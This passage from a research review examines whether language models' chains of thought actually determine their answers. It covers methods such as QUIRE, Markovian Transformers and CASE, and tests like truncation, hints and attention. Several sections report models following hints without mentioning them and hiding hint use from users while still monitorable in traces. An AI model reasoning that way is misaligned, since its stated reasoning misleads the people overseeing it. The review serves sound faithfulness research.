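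The puzzles list facts and rules and ask whether a statement follows from them. In one example, the chain left out "Gary is quiet" and the rule "All round, quiet things are not blue", but the model still answered correctly. Luck may explain some of these cases. On ProofWriter, only 7 of the 36 wrong chains were followed by a right answer, which is no more than guessing would produce. On ProntoQA, where every answer is true or false, 17 of 23 wrong chains were, which luck is less likely to explain.

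To find the source of the right answers, Li and colleagues compared these cases with ones in which both chain and answer were correct. The faulty chains drew less on the question, as measured by how much the question reduced the model's uncertainty about the chain's words, and contributed less to the answer. Li and colleagues measured contributions with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input token raised the probability of an output token. When they ranked the question's statements by contribution, the ones missing from the chain came near the top more often than in an average case or a random ranking.

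This is the strongest argument for leaving the question visible. In 100 logic puzzles, direct access to the question may have corrected up to 24 answers, and it apparently made none wrong. However, Li and colleagues did not delete a statement from the question to see whether the answer changed, so they did not confirm that the model used it. They also did not test a rationale-only predictor on the same chains, some of which may have reached the right conclusion through a faulty step. The puzzles contained no misleading hints, so there was little chance for direct access to cause errors.

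### QUIRE: putting the lost facts back

Li and colleagues used these findings to design QUIRE (Question Information Recall and Enhancement). QUIRE first has the model answer in the usual way. It then finds the three statements in the question that contributed most to that answer, adds them to the prompt as hints, and has the model write new chains. It chooses the final answer by a vote among the new chains' answers, giving more weight to chains that draw more on the question.

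The table compares QUIRE with ordinary chain of thought and with self-consistency, which samples several chains and takes the most common answer. The faithfulness score is higher when right answers have chains that resemble a reference solution and wrong answers have chains that don't.

| Model and method | ProofWriter accuracy (%) | ProntoQA accuracy (%) | ProofWriter faithfulness | ProntoQA faithfulness |
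|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, chain of thought | 59.2 | 86.8 | 55.7 | 78.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B, self-consistency | 60.6 | 93.2 | 57.8 | 83.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, QUIRE without recalled statements | 60.2 | 95.0 | 57.0 | 84.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, QUIRE | 63.0 | 95.0 | 58.0 | 89.2 |
| Gemma2-9B, chain of thought | 65.0 | 77.0 | 52.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemma2-9B, self-consistency | 31.0 | 81.0 | 50.3 | 60.5 |
| Gemma2-9B, QUIRE | 65.0 | 92.5 | 56.3 | 69.5 |

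With Llama, QUIRE's largest gains over self-consistency are 2.4 points of accuracy on ProofWriter (12 of 500 questions) and 5.6 points of faithfulness on ProntoQA. With Gemma, QUIRE gains a lot on ProntoQA but only matches ordinary chain of thought on ProofWriter, where self-consistency does very badly. Recalling statements gave the reader a better chain from Llama on ProntoQA, raising the faithfulness score by 4.6 points, but made no difference to accuracy.

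The faithfulness score does not measure whether the answer depends on the chain. Another method in the comparison, in which the model revises its own work, got the highest score on ProofWriter with Gemma (58.6), although only 18.5% of its answers were right. It got credit for poor chains that led to wrong answers.

QUIRE leaves the question visible but moves some of what the model took directly from it into the chain, where a reader can check it. It would presumably do the same with a misleading statement if the first answer had relied on one.

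### Cutting and corrupting the chain

A wrong chain with a right answer is easy to notice, but when both are right, a researcher has to intervene to find out whether the answer depended on the chain. Most such tests go back to 2023, when Lanham, Chen and colleagues tried several in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a model with 175 billion parameters that could see the question throughout. The tests included cutting the chain short and inserting a mistake, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used on decomposed questions. After an inserted mistake, the model writes a new continuation of the chain before it answers.

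The scores below are roughly the share of answers that change when one cuts the chain or inserts a mistake, averaged over every possible place to do so.

| Dataset | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) | Score, chain cut short | Score, mistake inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
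| OpenBookQA (science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model depended on its chain most in algebra, where it did poorly without one, and hardly at all on easy science questions. But dependence did not always match the gain in accuracy. On LogiQA, the chain often changed the answer but improved accuracy by only a point. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models depended less on their chains on most tasks, as one would expect if they can answer more questions directly.

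They also replaced the whole chain with rows of dots to test whether models benefit just from having more tokens to compute over. Accuracy did not rise. But *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that such filler helps Qwen3-235B, a much newer model, multiply four-digit numbers. The benefit remained even when the filler tokens could not attend to anything before them, so part of it may not come from hidden work on the question.

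### Answers that exist before the reasoning

A model can ignore its chain of thought only if it can work out the answer from the question. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) looked for such early answers in Gemma-3-4B-it, a chat model with 4 billion parameters. They took 258 questions that the model answered correctly, used two methods to decode its internal states into words, and checked whether the correct answer was the top word anywhere before the first token of reasoning.

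For questions that need a single fact, the right answer appeared early in 89% to 92% of cases, depending on the decoding method. The figures were 39% to 43% for questions that combine two facts and 53% to 63% for deductions and puzzles about changing states. A plausible wrong answer appeared early in at most 5% of these cases. For puzzles about putting objects in order, the right answer appeared early in only 5% to 7% of cases, less often than a wrong one, so the model seems to have needed the written steps.

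However, a model may not use all the information that a researcher can decode from it. When Zahedi and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could decode "Texas" both at the word "Dallas" and at the last word of the prompt. Replacing "Texas" with "California" at "Dallas" changed the answer to Sacramento, but the same replacement at the last word did not. They didn't make these replacements in the study of early answers, so those percentages measure how often the model could have bypassed its reasoning, not how often it did.

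### A causal audit of small models

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, did intervene on internal states. They ran a model on a prompt with a chain of thought and on a matching prompt without one. At the positions of the chain's tokens, they replaced the internal states from the first run with those from the second, and measured how far the log-probability of a fixed answer fell. They then did the same at an equal number of random positions outside the chain. With the two falls written as Δ(chain) and Δ(control), and negative values counted as zero, the score is

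influence = max(0, Δ(chain) − Δ(control)) / (Δ(chain) + Δ(control)),

and "bypass" is 1 minus the influence. If replacing the chain's states lowers the log-probability by 3 and the control lowers it by 1, the influence is 0.5.

The main test used eight items and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. Scores averaged over the model's layers were 0 for both factual questions, between 0 and 0.13 for the three arithmetic problems, and 0, 0.37 and 0.56 for the three logic problems. The model got the highest-scoring problem wrong. Two of the arithmetic problems had low averages but reached the maximum of 1 in some layers.

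Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that bypass is the dominant pattern, but an influence score of 0 is weaker evidence of bypass than it seems. The random positions are in the rest of the prompt, which includes the question, so the score is 0 whenever disturbing those tokens does as much damage as disturbing the chain, even if both do a lot.

A larger test on ten TruthfulQA questions also found almost no influence, but its prompts contained only the instruction to think step by step, with no reasoning for the answer to bypass. On 20 mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, whose prompts included worked solutions, the influence ranged from 0 to 0.87 and averaged 0.37. That test used DialoGPT-large, an old conversational model. The audit therefore shows that influence varies widely between problems, but it provides little evidence about factual questions in general and none about large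 current models.

### Where the last token attends

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, measured attention instead. They gave 15 GSM8K problems to a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. At the final answer token, 29% of the attention went to the chain and 71% to the question.

The 71% figure does not show how much the answer bypasses the chain, because attention weights do not measure influence. An attention weight scales the vector that one token receives from another, and Zahedi and colleagues point out that a heavily weighted token contributes little if its vector is small. Even a small share of attention can determine the answer. If the chain for the pens problem ends in "= 66", the model only has to copy that number. The question and the chain are also not cleanly separate, because the chain's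 internal states already carry information from the question.

The choice of tokens also matters. The first token of a text often attracts a lot of attention, whatever it is. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) treats it as a separate segment, but Basu and Chakraborty's two shares add up to 100%, so they must have either left it out or counted it in one of the two. A single answer token can also be unrepresentative. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) followed attention through whole answers on GSM8K and found that it moves steadily from the start of the reasoning to the end as the model writes the answer. This suggests that models read their reasoning in order, but it also does not show that the reasoning determines the answer.

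Basu and Chakraborty's own results illustrate the problem. They compared attention to real chains with attention to chains with shuffled sentences. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the difference on GSM8K was zero, which they take to mean that the model attends to the chain's position and not its content. Yet removing a single step changed that model's answer 55% of the time.

### Models trained to reason

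The same paper covers 16 large models, and its main test is removing single steps. Basu and Chakraborty define *necessity* as the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and *sufficiency* as the share that lead to the original answer without the others. The model sees the question in both tests. The table shows some of their results, in percent, for classifying the sentiment of short film reviews and for solving mathematics problems from GSM8K.

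| Model | Sentiment: necessity | Sentiment: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 96.7 | 3.6 | 93.4 |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4 | 96.8 | 15.7 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems makes models depend on their reasoning steps, whereas merely writing thoughts before answering does not. There are good reasons to doubt this contrast.

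The sufficiency figures for o4-mini are implausibly low. The model saw the whole review along with one reasoning step and had to label the review "positive" or "negative", yet it repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Most likely, o4-mini often produced no readable answer to these unusual prompts and the test counted this as a change, which would also inflate necessity. Basu and Chakraborty had already found one error of this kind. After they corrected the program that extracts answers, Claude Opus's necessity on news topics fell from 73% to 3.5%.

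The grouping of models is also doubtful. The DeepSeek-R1 model in the table is a smaller one, trained to imitate R1's solutions rather than by reinforcement learning. The paper lists GPT-OSS-120B as general-purpose, although OpenAI trained its reasoning with reinforcement learning. Basu and Chakraborty classify Grok-4 partly by its behaviour in these tests, which makes the argument circular. They also cite a contrary finding from *RFEval*, that reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

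A comparison within the same models is more convincing. For three of the general-purpose models, Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial reviews with either one clear cue or several conflicting ones, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Necessity was 3% to 18% with one cue and 28% to 35% with conflicting cues. If the review alone settles the answer, no single step matters much. So low necessity on easy questions may mean only that the model did not need the missing step, which is harmless if the step was true and the answer correct.

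### Whether an unmentioned influence is unfaithful

Bypass causes more concern when the question contains a hint that the chain doesn't mention. Many studies count a chain as unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A written explanation has to compress a computation spread over many parts of a network, so it cannot include every influence, but what it includes may still be true.

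They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, none of them specialised for reasoning. The hints were a professor's opinion, an answer placed in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the chains were unfaithful in every setting. But many of the same chains passed other tests. In one, the researchers trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, forgetting one of the steps changed the answer in at least half of the chains they could test this way.

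Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains per question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 chains would mention the hint. For the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 90%, and they take the rise from one sample to 16 as a sign of incompleteness. This is weak evidence, because the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of samples in any case. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would give 89%, but a person reading one chain would find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. For the other two hints, extra samples made little difference.

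Their causal test bears more directly on the choice between the two designs. It separates two routes by which a hint can change the answer:

- The *direct effect* is the change when they add the hint to the question but keep the chain that the model wrote without it.
- The *indirect effect* is the change when they leave the hint out but supply the chain that the model wrote after seeing it.

For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in every model and dataset, even though the chains did not mention the hint. The direct effect was often about as large. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, while the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares.

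The objection is therefore partly right. When a hint works only through the chain, the chain does determine the answer. Hiding the question from the predictor would not help, because the hint has already shaped the chain the predictor reads, much as "Iran" shaped the choice of words in the film review. But any direct effect of the hint on the answer bypasses the chain, and a predictor that sees only the rationale would remove that effect. In both cases, a reader of the chain would not learn that the hint had mattered.

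Part of the dispute also comes from how faithfulness is measured. A chain can mention a hint, such as a professor's suggested answer, then set it aside and present the same answer as independently reached. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares a keyword search, which counts any mention of the hint as faithful, with a language model that judges whether the chain presents the hint as a reason for the answer. The two methods' faithfulness rates differed by 2.9 to 43.4 percentage points, depending on the type of hint.

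For reasoning models, the result also depends on whether one reads the thinking trace or the final answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking traces but in none of its answers to the user.

Hints that take some working out are harder for a model to use without mentioning them. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with simple hints and with hints that required a calculation. All of the models sometimes followed simple hints without saying so, at rates that varied about tenfold. They rarely did so when the hint required a calculation. The clear exception was Qwen3.5-122B, which chose the answer such a hint pointed to, without mentioning the hint, 17 percentage points more often than it chose that answer when there was no hint.

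## Training a model to answer from its chain of thought alone: Markovian Transformers

An ordinary language model can still see the question when it answers, so its chain of thought doesn't have to make sense by itself. Viteri and colleagues train a model to answer from its chain of thought alone, without the question. They call the model *Markovian* because its answer depends only on the chain, just as the next state in a Markov process depends only on the current one. They first posted the method in 2024 and presented a heavily revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

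### How the training works

One model does both jobs. It reads the question Q and writes a chain R of limited length. The question is then deleted, along with any internal states computed from it, and the same model estimates the probability of the correct answer A from R. The reward for a chain is

ln π(A | R) − ln π′(A | R′),

where π is the model in training, π′ is a frozen copy of the original model, and R′ is the chain that the frozen copy writes for the same question. If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and the frozen copy gives it 15%, the reward is ln(0.60/0.15), or about 1.39. A chain that makes the right answer likelier without settling it still earns something.

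Training raises this reward in two ways. The model writes several chains for a question, and a policy gradient makes the better ones more probable in future. The same weights also score the answer, so training can improve the scoring directly. The gradient of the expected reward has a term for each:

reward × ∇ ln p(R | Q) + ∇ ln π(A | R).

The first term trains the model to write useful chains of thought, and the second trains it to predict answers from them. An earlier version of the method kept the answer predictor frozen, so training improved only the model's ability to write the chains.

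The frozen baseline has little effect on training, even though it appears in the formula. Before each update, Viteri and colleagues standardise the rewards within a batch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Every chain's reward in the batch includes the same baseline score, so subtracting the mean cancels it. The baseline doesn't affect the second term either, because the frozen copy never changes. In the final method, it mostly measures how much the model has improved.

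A penalty with a weight of 0.1 discourages the model's word probabilities from moving far from those of the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty would be large for a chain full of odd symbols but small for "The answer is B", which the original model might well have written.

The length limit is supposed to stop the model from passing everything through the chain. Viteri and colleagues originally argued that the chain must be shorter than the text it predicts, since otherwise the model could write its prediction into the chain. Their experiment with Wikipedia articles meets this condition, because 50 tokens of chain had to help predict the next 100 tokens, but questions whose answer is a number or a letter do not. For those questions, they rely on the answer being hard to find without working, which is a reasonable safeguard for a sum of fifteen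 numbers but a weak one for a multiple-choice question that the model can answer at once.

### The matched comparison

Viteri and colleagues build the input-visible version by changing only the answer's score, from ln π(A | R) to ln π(A | Q, R). An earlier version of their paper left this comparison out, partly because of the compute it required. Each predictor trains on the kind of text it receives at test time, but the change also affects how the model writes its chains, because a chain doesn't need to repeat the question when the predictor can see it. The comparison is therefore between two whole systems, not two predictors given the same chains.

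The tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct covered five tasks. SVAMP contains simpler word problems than GSM8K. ARC-Challenge contains hard school science questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects. The arithmetic task is to add fifteen numbers below 100. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Chain limit (tokens) | Untrained baseline | Rationale-only | Input-visible | Effect of hiding Q (points) |
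|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 100 | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 | −6.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 50 | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 | +1.3 |
| MMLU | 150 | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 | −13.2 |
| SVAMP | 50 | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 | −1.0 |
| Arithmetic | 150 | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | +1.0 |

Hiding the question lowers scores by 3.6 points on average, and Viteri and colleagues say that this version still recovers most of the gains of the input-visible one. The loss varies widely between tasks. MMLU accounts for nearly three quarters of the total loss, and the mean loss on the other tasks is 1.2 points.

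The differences on ARC-Challenge, SVAMP and arithmetic are within sampling error. The confidence intervals extend about five points either side of each ARC score, nearly six for SVAMP and about two for arithmetic. On GSM8K and MMLU they extend less than three points, so those two losses exceed sampling error. However, the intervals are about as wide as the number of test questions alone would produce, so they probably leave out differences between training runs, which can be large. In the earlier version, three rationale-only runs on GSM8K ended at 58.2%, 62.9% and 69.1%. Those runs used a different training algorithm, but their spread is almost twice the gap in the table between showing and hiding the question.

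The results also depend on the training algorithm. Expert iteration, which trains only on chains with unusually high rewards, brought the rationale-only score on GSM8K to 61.6%. The "Unnorm" variant reached 62.8% on MMLU, cutting the loss there by about half. Another variant, which compared each reward with a running average of past ones, collapsed to 0% on both GSM8K and SVAMP. Comparing the best of several rationale-only variants with the single input-visible one would be unfair. Still, changing the training recipe can shift a score by more than half the measured gap, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much the bottleneck lowers scores.

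In the Wikipedia experiment, the model that saw only the rationale had a better log-likelihood (−2.56) than the model that also saw the start of the article (−2.90). Extra input can't make an ideal predictor worse, so the difference must come from the training or from how the text was presented.

Viteri and colleagues also trained a second model, Qwen3 4B, but did not train a comparison version whose answer predictor also sees the input. Its rationale-only accuracy rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K and from 39.8% to 85.0% on ARC-Challenge. On arithmetic, accuracy rose only from 0.0% to 0.5%, so the method can fail on a task that another model of modest size learns almost perfectly.

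### Why the untrained scores are so low

Viteri and colleagues' baseline measures how well the original Llama model performs in an unfamiliar, restrictive format, so the rise from 19.6% to 57.1% on GSM8K does not mean that Llama became three times as good at mathematics. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BOW*, tested the same untrained model in the ordinary way, with the question visible and a vote over ten chains. It scored 89.3% on ARC-Challenge and 72.9% on MMLU. Both of Viteri and colleagues' trained systems score below these figures, although voting helps somewhat and the prompts differ.

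The untrained model does badly because it wastes the space in its chain of thought. Asked to add fifteen numbers, it used the whole chain for advice, such as adding the numbers in groups or starting with the smallest, and never began the sum. In a problem about frogs, where the largest weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, its chain ended at 10x = 120. An input-visible predictor could finish that calculation, but one that reads only the chain can't see that the question asks for the difference between the two weights.

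The instructions for arithmetic and GSM8K include the token limit but don't mention that the question will be removed. The answer format also causes problems. In the earlier version, Viteri and colleagues found that the frozen predictor put some of its probability after "Answer:" on tokens that weren't numbers. The MMLU baseline of 21.4% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the untrained model probably often failed to name an option. The tight length limit may also lower the baselines. The earlier version allowed up to 150 tokens instead of 100 and had a GSM8K baseline of 35.9%, though other parts of the set-up also differed.

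After training, the model keeps a running total of the fifteen numbers and ends with "The answer is 761". In the frog problem, it restates the 120 pounds and the factor of ten, then divides to get 12 and subtracts to get 108. The Markovian reward penalizes leaving out information from the question, so the model learns to write chains that can be understood without it.

The reward depends on how much information the chain gives about the answer, and that information need not be reasoning. In the Wikipedia experiment, one passage about Boones Mill, Virginia, broke off in the middle of a sentence about census figures. The untrained model filled its chain with generic remarks about scenery and farming. The trained model copied a few sentences from the passage and ended with the unfinished one, so that the predictor could continue it. This was a good strategy for the task, but the chain contained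 no reasoning to inspect.

### Why MMLU loses most

One possible cause is that the predictor can't see the answer options. If they are removed with the question, a chain that concludes "photosynthesis" is of little use to a predictor that has to name a letter. Viteri and colleagues print their instructions for arithmetic, GSM8K and Wikipedia but not for the multiple-choice tasks. Their definition replaces the whole question with the chain, which would remove any options printed with the question. But ARC-Challenge is also multiple-choice and shows no loss, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

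The length limit alone can't explain this either, since MMLU's limit is three times ARC's. But MMLU's questions are longer and more varied. Some include a legal case or a patient's history, and 150 tokens may be too few to restate one of those and reason about it. On SVAMP, the limit may be lowering both designs' scores. They score only 42% to 43% on these simple problems, well below their results on the harder GSM8K, where chains can be twice as long.

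In principle, though, the bottleneck can handle a question of any length, because the model sees the whole question while writing its chain of thought and needs only one more token to pass on the letter of its answer. If the model always ended its chain with its best answer, the rationale-only predictor could copy that answer and lose no accuracy. The loss on MMLU therefore suggests that the chains often failed to state the answer the model could have given directly. Better training might close much of the gap, as the "Unnorm" variant's result also suggests, but it is unclear whether it would improve the reasoning or teach the model to write down the letter.

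Arithmetic is different because a second look at the question helps very little. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, has a fixed number of layers, so each pass through it can carry out only a fixed number of consecutive steps, however long the problem is. The paper defines a task's *ceiling* as the best accuracy that any computation with this limit can reach. Replacing the chain with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content keeps accuracy at or below the ceiling, even if the model can still see the question. Producing a short answer after the chain takes only a pass or so, so any work that needs many consecutive steps must already be in the chain.

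When He and colleagues erased the chains of open reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. The theorem doesn't cover long sums directly, because shallow circuits can in principle add a list of numbers. In practice, an 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to add fifteen numbers in a single pass, so it gains nothing from seeing them again. Many MMLU questions test knowledge that a model can recall in a single pass, so direct access to the question is far more valuable there.

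### Hiding the question only from the reward

Some related methods train on ordinary text and reward a chain of thought for helping to predict the next word. *RLP* (2025) leaves the preceding text visible to the predictor. Its reward is the increase in the next word's log-probability when a thought is added to that text, so a thought that the predictor ignores gets roughly zero reward.

Shen and colleagues instead hide the text from their scorer, a frozen model that reads only the reasoning. A scorer that also saw the text could give the right word a high probability while ignoring the reasoning. Their models then answer ordinary test questions with everything visible. Over ten benchmarks, the basic version of *BOW* averaged 68.2% with Llama-3.1-8B, against 66.9% for a simplified form of RLP's reward. With Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 69.7% and 69.6%. The two methods also differ in other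 ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the scorer sees. It does suggest that a bottleneck lowers accuracy mainly because the model has to answer without the question, not because it was trained that way.

### Damaging the chain

To test whether their models depend on the chain of thought, Viteri and colleagues damaged it, for example by deleting characters, changing digits or cutting off part of the text. They then compared how much accuracy the two designs lost. Averaged over the kinds and amounts of damage, the rationale-only model lost 25.0 points more than the input-visible one on ARC-Challenge and 5.3 points more on GSM8K, but 1.5 points less on arithmetic.

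Viteri and colleagues interpret the larger losses as evidence of stronger causal reliance on the chain. But a predictor with only one source of information will normally lose more accuracy when that source is damaged, whatever training has taught it, so the test largely confirms that the question was hidden. Suppose both designs score 79% on four-option questions and the damage makes the chain useless. The rationale-only predictor must guess, so it falls to 25%, a loss of 54 points. If the input-visible predictor can get 75% from the question alone, it loses only 4. The 50-point difference would be the same whether the input-visible predictor had relied on its intact chain or never read it.

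The differences between tasks fit this account. A model can often answer ARC-Challenge questions without a chain, so seeing the question limits the damage. Seeing it doesn't help this way on a long sum, where the two designs are about equally fragile. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes the same tendency in ordinary input-visible models, whose answers come to depend on the chain as a task gets harder for the model. On arithmetic, the input-visible model evidently depends on its chain already, so hiding the question doesn't increase that dependence.

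On ARC-Challenge, seeing the question did not measurably improve accuracy when the chains were intact, but improved it greatly when they were damaged. The accuracy lost to a bottleneck therefore depends on how often the first stage writes a bad chain. Deleting characters and altering digits are poor ways to estimate that loss, because a model's own faulty chains are usually fluent.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) calls the underlying problem the *question-solvability confound*. If a model is about as accurate from the question alone as with the chain, its robustness to a damaged chain is not evidence of how it uses an intact one. The paper recommends measuring question-only accuracy first and drawing conclusions only where the chain makes a clear difference. Measuring this on ARC-Challenge would show how much of the 25 points the model can get without a chain.

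Garcia also shows that copying a stated answer can look like reasoning in such tests. With Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, corrupting the last third of the chain lowered accuracy by 76 points when the chain ended by stating the answer. When he removed that statement and kept the rest of the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. In another test, he gave models correct working followed by a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, while a 32-billion-parameter model did so in about 1%.

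The smaller models still copied even though they could see the question. A rationale-only predictor of similar size is probably even more likely to copy, because it can't see the question. In Viteri and colleagues' earlier experiments on addition, up to 90% of the trained chains contained the correct answer word for word. Early in training, removing just the last tenth of a chain began to hurt performance. They attribute this to important steps or intermediate results near the end, but removing a stated answer would have the same effect.

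Another test avoids part of the difficulty. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes edits to the reasoning that should lead to a specific new answer, and counts how often the model switches to it. A switch to the expected answer is better evidence that the model followed the text than a drop in accuracy, which garbled input could also cause. The rationale-only design would still have an advantage, because nothing in its input contradicts the edit. A more informative comparison would give both trained models the question and the same edited chain. If the Markovian model still followed the chain more often, its training would have changed how it weighs the chain against the question, which a test that hides the question can't show.

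In their earlier version, Viteri and colleagues did compare damage with and without the question, using the same chains:

[ln P(A | R) − ln P(A | damaged R)] − [ln P(A | Q, R) − ln P(A | Q, damaged R)].

This difference grew during training. Before training, the chains contain little information about the answer, so damaging them has little effect on predictions in either condition. As the chains become more informative, damaging them hurts a predictor without the question more, because the other predictor can still draw on the question. The growth is therefore good evidence that training put more information about the answer into the chain, but not that the model relies on the chain over the question when both are available.

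### Sufficient, but silent about the first stage

Viteri and colleagues therefore claim only that the method is meant to make the chain of thought sufficient for the answer. It does not show how the model reached that answer, which it may have done before writing the chain.

Viteri and colleagues have evidence against the chains being a private code that only Llama can read. As training made the chains more useful to Llama for predicting answers, they also became more useful to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, and GPT-2 is probably too weak to decode anything sophisticated. But a chain that simply stated the answer would transfer between models just as well. Viteri and colleagues suggest having people predict the answer from the chain, which they had not done. That would better test whether the chains are readable, although people can copy a stated answer too.

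In one of the paper's early examples, Mistral 7B added fifteen numbers step by step, wrote 609 + 95 = 694 instead of 704, and ended with 814 when the correct total was 824. 814 is the only total available to a predictor that doesn't see the question. If the predictor copies it, the answer will be wrong, but a reader can still find the mistake by checking the sums.

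## Hiding part of the question at answer time: CASE

Viteri and colleagues removed the whole question, so the chain of thought had to contain everything the answer depended on. *CASE* (Causal Alignment and Structural Enforcement) hides only the part of the question that lets a model work out the answer without its chain. Wang and colleagues fine-tune a model to follow its chain, then use an attention mask to hide the question's wording when the model answers, leaving the answer options visible on multiple-choice tests.

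One example in the CASE paper shows the fault that CASE is meant to remove, an answer that contradicts the model's own reasoning. An ARC-Challenge question asks what students can determine about two fossils from different rock layers just by observing them. A model fine-tuned with an earlier method wrote that the students could find the fossils' relative age but not their exact age, then chose "the exact age of the fossils". The CASE model wrote that the students could infer the likely time period and environment, and chose the correct option, the type of environment.

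### Training on altered chains and altered questions

The training data start as questions with chains and answers written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. Wang and colleagues keep only the examples with correct answers and make three altered versions of each:

- *Counterfactual reasoning*: the question stays the same, but the chain argues for a wrong answer, and the model must give that wrong answer.
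- *Biased question*: the question gains the sentence "An MIT professor believes the answer is...", followed by a wrong option. The chain and the correct answer stay the same.
- *Empty question*: the question disappears, while the options, the chain and the correct answer remain.

The model learns to write both the chain and the answer on the original examples, but only the answer on the altered ones, since it would otherwise learn to argue for wrong answers.

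The counterfactual examples work like the corresponding loss in FRODO, which penalizes a model for ignoring the chain. The empty questions train the model to answer from the chain and options, which prepares it for the mask. The biased questions should teach it to keep its answer when only the question changes. But every biased question uses the same sentence about a professor, so the model could learn to ignore that sentence and still be swayed by other cues. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness tests do not include hints, so they don't show whether this happens.

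The mask itself needs no training. When a language model writes a token, each attention layer scores the earlier tokens and converts the scores into weights. For answer tokens, CASE sets the score of every hidden question token to minus infinity in every layer, so the hidden tokens get zero weight. The model can still attend to the whole question while it writes its chain.

### Four measures of faithfulness

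Wang and colleagues use two tests from Lanham and colleagues and two from Paul and colleagues:

- *Filler tokens*: replace the whole chain with dots and count the share of answers that change.
- *Early answering*: cut the chain after each sentence, starting with no chain at all, and check whether the answer already matches the final one. The score is 1 minus the area under the resulting curve of matches, so it is 0 if the answer is the same at every cut.
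- *Controlled indirect effect*: keep the question, substitute a chain that argues for a different answer, and count the share of answers that change.
- *Controlled direct effect*: keep the chain, substitute a question with a different correct answer, and count the share of answers that change.

A faithful model should score high on the first three and low on the direct effect. Paul and colleagues calculated the two effects as differences in accuracy, so switches from one wrong answer to another did not affect their figures. *CASE* counts these switches, so the two papers' numbers are not comparable.

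The names come from causal statistics. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) calls a direct effect "controlled" when the researcher sets the intermediate variable, here the chain, to a chosen value. He points out that indirect effects have no controlled version, because holding variables fixed cannot switch off a direct path. The "controlled indirect effect" in *CASE* leaves the direct path open unless the mask is on. It measures how much the chain affects the answer when the question stays the same, so it tests necessity.

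### What the mask costs

Isolating the accuracy lost by hiding the question requires testing the same trained model with and without the mask. Wang and colleagues report this comparison for three models and four datasets, with 500 test questions each. Besides ARC, the datasets are StrategyQA (true/false questions) and LogiQA (multiple-choice logic problems). Each cell shows accuracy (%) without the mask, then with it.

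| Model | Version | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | StrategyQA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 92.2 → 93.4 | 86.2 → 84.4 | 60.8 → 61.0 | 45.0 → 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained | 94.6 → 94.4 | 88.8 → 86.8 | 71.8 → 76.6 | 53.8 → 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 96.4 → 96.0 | 91.8 → 90.0 | 74.0 → 73.4 | 52.0 → 54.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained | 96.8 → 96.6 | 92.4 → 90.8 | 76.6 → 78.2 | 55.6 → 54.6 |
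| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Original | 85.6 → 80.8 | 72.8 → 66.6 | 60.8 → 61.6 | 26.0 → 26.2 |
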